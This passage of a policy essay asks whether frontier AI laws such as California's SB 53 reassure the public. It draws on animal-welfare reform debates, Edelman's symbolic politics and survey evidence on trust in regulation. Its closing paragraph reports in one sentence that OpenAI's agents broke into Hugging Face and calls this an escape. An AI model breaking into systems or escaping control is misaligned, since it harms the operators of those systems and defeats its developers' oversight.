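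Friedrich replies that a pregnant sow in a crate would want to get out, whatever happens to the meat industry later. He thinks reform also leads towards abolition, because people who accept that a hen's suffering matters may begin to ask why they eat hens. He adds that pork and egg producers would hardly have spent $10 million opposing a California ballot measure against cages and crates if reforms helped the industry. *Animal Rights Theory and Utilitarianism* quotes the philosopher Bernard Rollin saying that America has "never had a social and moral revolution that was not incremental".

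The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Friedrich says that egg consumption fell in European countries that banned battery cages early, compared with countries that didn't. But voters who ban cages early may already want fewer eggs. Francione denies that there is any credible evidence that reform reduces meat-eating, and points out that after 200 years of welfare standards people use more animals than ever. But that increase doesn't show what would have happened without the standards.

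Francione's worry applies to AI in one respect. When journalists asked about a pause, the European Commission could answer that it already had what it needed, which a government with no AI law could not have said. Campaigners for a halt also think they have a few years rather than 200, so a reform that leads slowly towards their goal may reach it too late.

In other respects, the case for supporting a modest law is stronger in AI. Requiring larger cages for hens doesn't help enforce a ban on eggs, but a government that wanted to halt frontier training would have to know who was doing it, how much computing power they were using and what results they were getting. Disclosure laws begin to provide that information. Winter and Bullock recommend reporting duties partly because governments would gain expertise in handling it. According to LawAI's summary, their strategy is meant to preserve democratic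 governments' ability to make good decisions later, which is useful whether or not one wants a halt.

The alternative to a modest law may also be worse. An article in Lawfare defending the original RAISE Act argued that if such laws fail, the likely result is worse law or none. That version still banned deploying unreasonably dangerous models, so the argument applies less strongly to the version New York kept.

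The political scientist Robert Garner takes a position between Francione's and Friedrich's. According to The Abolitionist Approach's *Commentary #22*, he would give animals a right not to suffer, or perhaps only not to suffer unacceptably, without forbidding all use of them. The bans on unreasonable risk that California's governor vetoed and New York repealed were similar. They would have let developers keep building models while prohibiting the worst dangers to the public. Someone who wants a halt could have supported those bans with fewer misgivings than a law that only requires reports.

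Francione's most useful point for AI campaigners is his reply to Friedrich, who compares animal welfare reform to Amnesty International's work against torture. Francione answers that Amnesty doesn't give awards to governments that torture less. A group that wants to halt AI development could likewise support a disclosure bill without thanking the companies for accepting it, and ask for a clause stating that compliance doesn't imply approval. The group would have a much stronger reason to oppose a bill that also stopped states from banning frontier development, because states could then no longer make the decision the group wants.

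## Whether these laws make frontier development more accepted

Francione objects to animal welfare laws partly because he thinks people who know that a law protects hens feel better about eating eggs. Frontier AI laws could similarly make the public more comfortable with frontier development, whatever their texts permit. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it might give Californians a false sense of security, and a year later he wrote that SB 53 would increase public confidence in how companies develop frontier models. He could have been right about both bills, since a false sense of security can feel much like confidence to the person who has it.

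### How a law can reassure

The American political scientist Murray Edelman gave the best-known account of this effect in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). In his account, a small, organized group, such as the companies in an industry, wants money or freedom to act from a regulatory law and follows its details closely. The large, unorganized public mostly wants to know that somebody has dealt with a threat. His earlier article, *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), calls these interests in resources and interests in symbols. One law can satisfy both groups if the public hears the announcement and stops worrying while the industry gets favourable details. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010), Edelman argued that such reassurance lets organized groups claim more than they could have without the law.

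Edelman (1973) argued in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* that a gas or electric company that raised its rates every year on its own authority would provoke mass protests, but few people protest when a state commission permits the same increases. He thought government action has this effect when a subject makes many people anxious and the effects of a policy are hard to see. Laws against pollution, for instance, gave people who feared ecological catastrophe a sense of victory, though it was often unclear whether anyone would enforce them against powerful polluters. He also thought the most powerful symbols come from people who believe in them, so officials need not be deceiving anyone.

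Frontier AI meets both conditions. Many people fear it, and hardly anyone can judge whether a company's safety framework is any good. A Californian who hears that her state now regulates frontier AI may not learn that the companies write their own safety rules.

In *The Legitimation of Violence*, Jochnick and Normand (1994) made the harsher claim that the laws of war deliberately favour military necessity over humanitarian values, and so have "facilitated rather than restrained wartime violence". People assume that a legal war is just and humane, when it may only comply with technical guidelines. The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 repeatedly cited international law, and the war gained a reputation as one of the cleanest in history. Yet according to Jochnick and Normand, most independent studies put civilian deaths above 100,000. People could easily make the same mistake about a model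 whose developer "complies with California's frontier AI law". But we can't tell from the history of the laws of war how the public would have reacted to the bombing without a law to cite. Jochnick and Normand also didn't want to abandon the effort to humanize war.

Edelman's theory is also easy to apply too widely. Arnold Kling, the economist who wrote the Econlib post, used it to predict that a new federal agency for consumer finance would soothe the public while banks carried on as before. A reader asked why, then, the banks were fighting so hard over who would run it. The agency later obtained roughly $20 billion in refunds and debt relief for consumers. Many AI companies and investors also fought hard against SB 1047, which suggests that they expected it to burden them. SB 53 fits the theory better, because the legislature removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty before passing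 it.

A law can also give people good reasons to feel reassured. Smith, Gillespie and colleagues (2026), in *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services*, explain that laws and oversight can increase trust by making standards clear and punishing those who break them. They studied an Australian revenue office that had automated the seizure of unpaid debts from people's bank accounts. Seizure orders rose from about 7,000 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018, and complaints multiplied. The state ombudsman found that removing human judgement entirely was unlawful. The office then introduced an AI model to identify vulnerable debtors, whose cases a human reviews, and the new system gained wide acceptance. The office changed its practice before people came to accept it. SB 53 could lead to a similar change if a developer broke its own framework and the Attorney General sued, but a weak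 framework would give him few grounds to sue.

### When judges defer to a company's own rules

*When organizations rule* (Lauren Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) describes how the organizations a law regulates help determine what the law comes to require, a process it calls legal endogeneity. American employers responded to anti-discrimination laws by adopting grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. Lawyers and judges came to treat these as signs of compliance, and eventually some judges inferred from the mere existence of a policy that the employer hadn't discriminated. In the study's random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, this deference grew over time. It was most likely when the plaintiffs lacked clout and when a judge had to rule on features of an organization that nobody could observe.

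Employers needed decades to persuade judges that company procedures should carry legal weight. For frontier AI, the legislature gave company rules that weight in SB 53, which holds each large developer to its own framework.

Suppose a model helps a poisoner, and the victim's family sues the model's developer for negligence. The savings clause in SB 53 preserves their right to sue but doesn't define what a careful developer would have done. The company will show the jury its framework and its published risk assessments. Outsiders can't easily observe whether its engineers were careful, and one family has little clout against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A judge who deferred to these documents would give developers much of the protection that the legislature declined to give them. But publication could also help the family, because their lawyer could show that the company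 ignored its framework or that its rivals promised much more.

### Authorship by the public

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Gilad Abiri treats power as legitimate when people recognize it as rightful, which they do when they can see who made the rules, understand the reasons and challenge the results. He distinguishes "thin" legality, meaning public, stable and consistently applied rules, from "thick" legality, in which the political community itself writes and justifies the rules. He expects thin legality to increase acceptance quickly but considers legitimacy built on form alone fragile. Drawing on Lauren Edelman's work, he also warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which organizations publish policies that constrain nobody.

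In Abiri's view, companies can't achieve thick legality by themselves. He gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. The board may make those decisions less arbitrary, but it can't justify how much power Meta has over public speech. Better corporate procedure, he writes, "cannot, by itself, supply authorization". A legislature can supply it, because people already accept that it makes rules on their behalf.

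Abiri writes about AI systems that govern people, for example by ranking posts or filtering job applicants. A company that trains a more capable model isn't yet applying a rule to anyone, so part of his argument doesn't carry over. A rejected applicant can ask for reasons and appeal, but those remedies wouldn't help people harmed by a pandemic that a model helped cause.

Abiri's point about the Oversight Board does apply to these laws. A safety framework explains how a company manages a catastrophic risk, but not why the company is entitled to expose other people to it. His demand for public authorship also applies, and may be easier to meet here, since legislatures have more experience deciding whether a dangerous industry may operate than writing values for a chatbot. By his standard, the public wrote SB 53's requirement that companies have a framework, but the companies wrote the safety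 rules themselves.

### Support for regulation and support for development

Polls find strong support for regulating AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Average agreement "that AI requires regulation" was clearly positive in every country. Respondents then chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals with randomly varied features. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. They also preferred government rules to self-regulation by companies, but only by about 3 points overall, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation.

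These answers don't show whether people want the development itself. Someone who wants all AI research stopped and someone who wants it to flourish under sensible rules can both strongly agree that AI requires regulation. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare rather than the training of frontier models, and respondents had no option to reject the technology.

The Future of Life Institute's poll of 2,000 American adults, taken shortly before it launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, came closer to separating support for regulation from acceptance of development. About 73% wanted robust regulation of advanced AI, while 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proved safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition, and few people will object to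 waiting for proof of safety, so the 64% may overstate support for a halt. Still, the poll suggests that many people who want regulation don't want companies to keep working towards superhuman AI under it.

In a survey of 3,513 UK residents, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* cites the figure as evidence that governments are regulating too little. A developer could also take it as evidence that laws would help win public acceptance of AI. *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023), based on a survey taken before the AI Act passed, likewise lists national laws among the most important measures for increasing trust.

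But people are often wrong about what would reassure them. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advice, cites surveys in which about 71% of investors who had used such services called professional designations or certificates very important in choosing a financial adviser. Yet the studies it reviews on how labels affect trust have mixed results. For example, seals on shopping websites raised trust, but a 2024 study found that labels certifying AI had no effect.

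### What happens when people learn about a law

Experiments avoid this problem by telling some people about a safeguard and comparing their answers with everyone else's. Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, ran two in Belgium. All participants read about government projects that used AI to find potholes, flag suspicious tax returns and track crowds through mobile phones, and that independent experts had raised questions about privacy. Some then learned that independent data lawyers would supervise the projects and that a new legal basis would set out what agencies could and couldn't do with AI. This had little effect on their trust or support. Existing attitudes, such as concern about privacy, predicted participants' answers far better. Kleizen and colleagues suggest that safeguards may still build trust over the long term by preventing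 scandals.

*Does Legality Produce Political Legitimacy?* (Fu, Xu and Zhang, 2025) tested the effects of having rules separately from the effects of enforcing them. Its 1,040 respondents, all urban residents of China, read fictional accounts of officials controlling citizens in an unnamed country, for example by censoring social media. The accounts varied in whether the state had issued rules for its officials, published the rules, trained officials to apply them accurately, and had officials explain their actions to people who asked. Issuing or publishing rules did not significantly affect how legitimate respondents thought the officials' actions were. Training raised perceived legitimacy by about 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and giving explanations raised it by about 0.3.

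*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites a 2021 draft of this work as direct evidence that legal form raises acceptance. The published results support the narrower claim that people respond to careful enforcement rather than to the rules themselves. If Californians are similar, a regulator that visibly enforces the law would increase acceptance more than a framework on a company's website. But the experiment tested how people in an authoritarian country judge officials, and Americans may judge private companies differently.

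Hearing about regulation can draw attention to the dangers of AI. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, showed more than a thousand American managers various proposals for regulating AI, which made them more aware of ethical issues. Managers have to comply with such rules, though, so they may react differently from the public.

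The strongest evidence that a disclosure law can reduce opposition comes from food. Vermont began requiring labels on genetically engineered food in July 2016. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) compared changes in attitudes in Vermont with changes elsewhere and estimated that the labels reduced opposition by 19%, although critics of labelling had long warned that shoppers would take them as a sign of danger. The surveys covered 7,800 people between 2014 and 2017, and opposition kept rising in the rest of the country, according to The Counter's *In Vermont, opposition to GMOs fell by almost 20 percent*. The legal requirement lasted only 27 days before a federal law replaced it, according to IFT's *Labeling may decrease opposition to genetically engineered food*.

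Like SB 53, Vermont's law made producers disclose something without banning any product. People then objected less to the product. But a shopper who reads a label can buy something else, and perhaps that control reassured Vermonters. Reading a developer's framework doesn't let anyone avoid the risk. The estimate also comes from a single small state, where other things may have changed at the same time.

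None of these studies told people about SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU AI Act and then asked whether companies should keep building frontier models, so they did not measure how those laws affect public acceptance. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans that included questions about slowing AI development and banning certain advanced AI technologies. A researcher could easily measure the effect of SB 53 by putting those questions to three randomly assigned groups. The first would hear nothing about the law, the second would hear only that California regulates frontier AI, and the third would also hear that developers write their own frameworks and decide for themselves when to release a model. If support for a ban were lower in the second group than in the first, but not in the third, people would find the law reassuring only because they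 misunderstood it.

### Who cites the laws, and who is not reassured

Newsom and the European Commission have both cited frontier AI laws to reassure people, but the companies have been more careful. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 formalized what it already did, and OpenAI proposed a national version of the state laws. Neither claimed that the public had consented to frontier development, but both treated regulation as a condition under which it continues. They could go further in their advertising, since American frontier laws don't prohibit companies from telling customers that the government has approved their products, as the rules for cigarettes do.

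Many people were not reassured by SB 53. The Statement on Superintelligence appeared 23 days after Newsom signed it, and nine states and four nonprofits sued frontier developers in 2026 while it was in force. This is weaker evidence against Murray Edelman's theory than it looks, because he expected a reassuring law to quiet the unorganized public, not attorneys general or advocacy groups with lawyers.

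Most of these legal moves also came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Kleizen and colleagues interviewed Belgian nongovernmental organizations and found that the groups paid little attention to an AI project's safeguards and judged it largely by past breaches of trust elsewhere. If the wider public judges frontier developers the same way, one well-publicized escape could undo any reassurance a disclosure law had provided.
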